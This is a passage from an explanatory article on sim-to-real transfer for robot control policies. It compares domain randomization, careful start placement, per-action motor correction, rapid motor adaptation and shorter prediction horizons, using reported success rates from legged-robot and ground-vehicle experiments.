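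Both problems occur with legged robots. In a simulated version of their tests, Dai and colleagues fitted the ground's friction to recorded data and got 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. The policy trained on that estimate failed every time. A policy trained on a wide range of loads and friction values kept the robot up, but only by making it walk in a deep crouch on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure. In Tan and colleagues' simulated tests, randomization made returns more consistent across environments but lowered the average. It also narrowed the gap between simulation and the real Minitaur robot, but because of the lower average, they recommend using it only where necessary.

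### Controlling where the robot starts

There is less evidence for remedies that reduce ε. The most direct is to place the robot and objects more carefully. When a replayed movement fails in simulation, *R2S-Eval* searches for a better starting position within one centimeter of the estimated one in each direction. This precision helps most when a small difference in the start can change whether the policy succeeds, and it makes no lasting difference if the policy corrects its errors anyway.

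Training from a wider range of starting states better prepares the policy for the differences that remain, though it doesn't reduce ε itself. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a policy for a four-legged Unitree Go1 in 4,096 parallel simulations. It varied the initial joint positions and velocities by 5 to 20 percent, along with friction, bounciness and mass. Transfer to the real robot was still difficult until the researchers added a learned motor model. This fits the theory, in which an error that recurs at every step usually lowers performance more than one at the start.

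Random pushes have a similar purpose. Tan and colleagues pushed their simulated robot every 1.2 seconds with a force of 130 to 220 newtons, enough to knock it off balance, so that it learned to recover from many postures. On the real Minitaur, though, training with pushes alone didn't make up for a simulator that modeled the motors poorly and left out delays.

### Correcting each action

Engineers can also reduce ζ by making the real robot behave more like the simulated one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *IDEA* with two small ground vehicles that had to reach their goals without colliding. The policy chooses simple actions, such as moving ahead 20 centimeters. A controller on the vehicle measures the movement and adjusts the motors until the vehicle has gone about that far. Because the controller compensates for how slippery the floor is, the policy doesn't need that information.

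With the controller, the real vehicles moved an average of 19.4 centimeters when the policy chose that action. With three comparison methods, including domain randomization, they moved 13.4 to 14.5 centimeters. The error per action was therefore about nine to eleven times smaller with the controller.

Each method had ten real runs on each of four navigation tasks. IDEA succeeded in 36 of its 40 runs, domain randomization in 14, and two methods that adapt to recent history in 20 and 21. Some of IDEA's advantage may come not from its controller but from making the two vehicles wait for each other before every action, which kept them coordinated but made the tasks take longer. The vehicles also relied on a motion-capture system for their positions, which most robots don't have outside a laboratory.

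*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to individual motors. The method makes each real motor follow a reference model, so engineers don't have to record the robot's motions to learn a correction.

### Working out the dynamics while moving

A policy can also adapt to the test environment as it runs. In the cart example, an error that normally halves at every step instead grows by 6 percent per step when a worn motor delivers only 20 percent of the commanded force. A policy that detected the weak motor could make its commands five times as large and restore the original halving. But if detection took 50 steps, the error would first grow about 18-fold.

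*RMA* (rapid motor adaptation, 2021) trains a policy to adapt to new dynamics in two stages. In simulation, the policy first receives eight numbers that summarize the true friction, load, motor strength and terrain. A second network then learns to estimate those numbers from the robot's states and actions over the last half second. On the real robot, where the true values are unknown, the policy uses the estimates, which the network updates about ten times per second.

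The researchers tested RMA on a 12-kilogram Unitree A1 robot, usually with five trials per task. The policy had trained with loads of up to 6 kilograms, but the robot carried up to 12 with a high success rate. With the adaptation network turned off, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward when the load exceeded 8 kilograms. With RMA, the robot also crossed an oily patch in 90 percent of runs. In one run, RMA's estimates changed soon after the feet began to slip, and the robot recovered its normal rhythm.

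A larger simulated test used 3,000 episodes per method, with conditions that changed during the episode:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization | 62.4% |
| Estimating the physical parameters directly | 56.5% |
| RMA with adaptation turned off | 52.1% |

Estimating friction, mass and the other parameters directly worked worse than estimating the summary. The policy needs only information about how to change its behavior, and different combinations of parameters may require the same change.

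The estimates also have to stay current. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) extended the method to Cassie, a two-legged robot. In simulation, performance dropped sharply when the researchers froze the estimate instead of updating it continually.

Adaptation can't correct errors that develop too fast. Liu and colleagues suggest that RMA did worse than their method on the ground vehicles partly because a policy that relies on recent history can respond to a disturbance only after it has had an effect. On the A1, sudden falls on stairs and legs caught on several obstacles at once sometimes caused failures.

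### Giving errors less time to grow

Errors that grow exponentially do little harm over a few steps. If the growth factor is 1.05 per step, the one-step mismatch is 0.001 and the starting states are identical, the divergence is at most 0.013 after 10 steps and 2.6 after 100.

Dai and colleagues studied how run length affects policies trained inside their learned model. Each run lasted a fixed number of predicted steps. They then tested the policies in 500 simulated episodes of 20 seconds each.

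| Length of predicted runs | Success with heavy load | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (0.2 s) | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| 100 steps (2 s) | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| 1,000 steps (20 s) | 71.4% | 12.6% |

The longest runs gave the worst results, as expected if the model's errors accumulated. The shortest runs were also worse than the middle length, probably because 0.2 seconds is too short to show the consequences of a bad step. The best length therefore depends on how quickly the model's errors grow.

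*Replanning* uses the same principle while the robot is running. The robot uses a model to plan a few steps ahead, carries out only the first action or two, measures its state and plans again. Each measurement removes the prediction error that has built up, although it doesn't return the robot to its intended path. Replanning still fails if the model is too inaccurate over the planned steps, as happened in the drone tests described earlier.

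A robot can also return to a familiar state between tasks. After each motion in *ASAP*'s real-world tests, a separate walking policy kept the humanoid balanced until the next one. The researchers added this step to avoid resetting the robot by hand, and they didn't measure its effect on error. In principle, it prevents the error from one motion from carrying over to the next. If the walking policy brings the robot back to within 0.01 of its usual starting state every 100 steps, the bound never exceeds 3.9 with the growth factor and mismatch above, however many motions the robot performs. This works only if the robot is still standing when the walking policy takes over.
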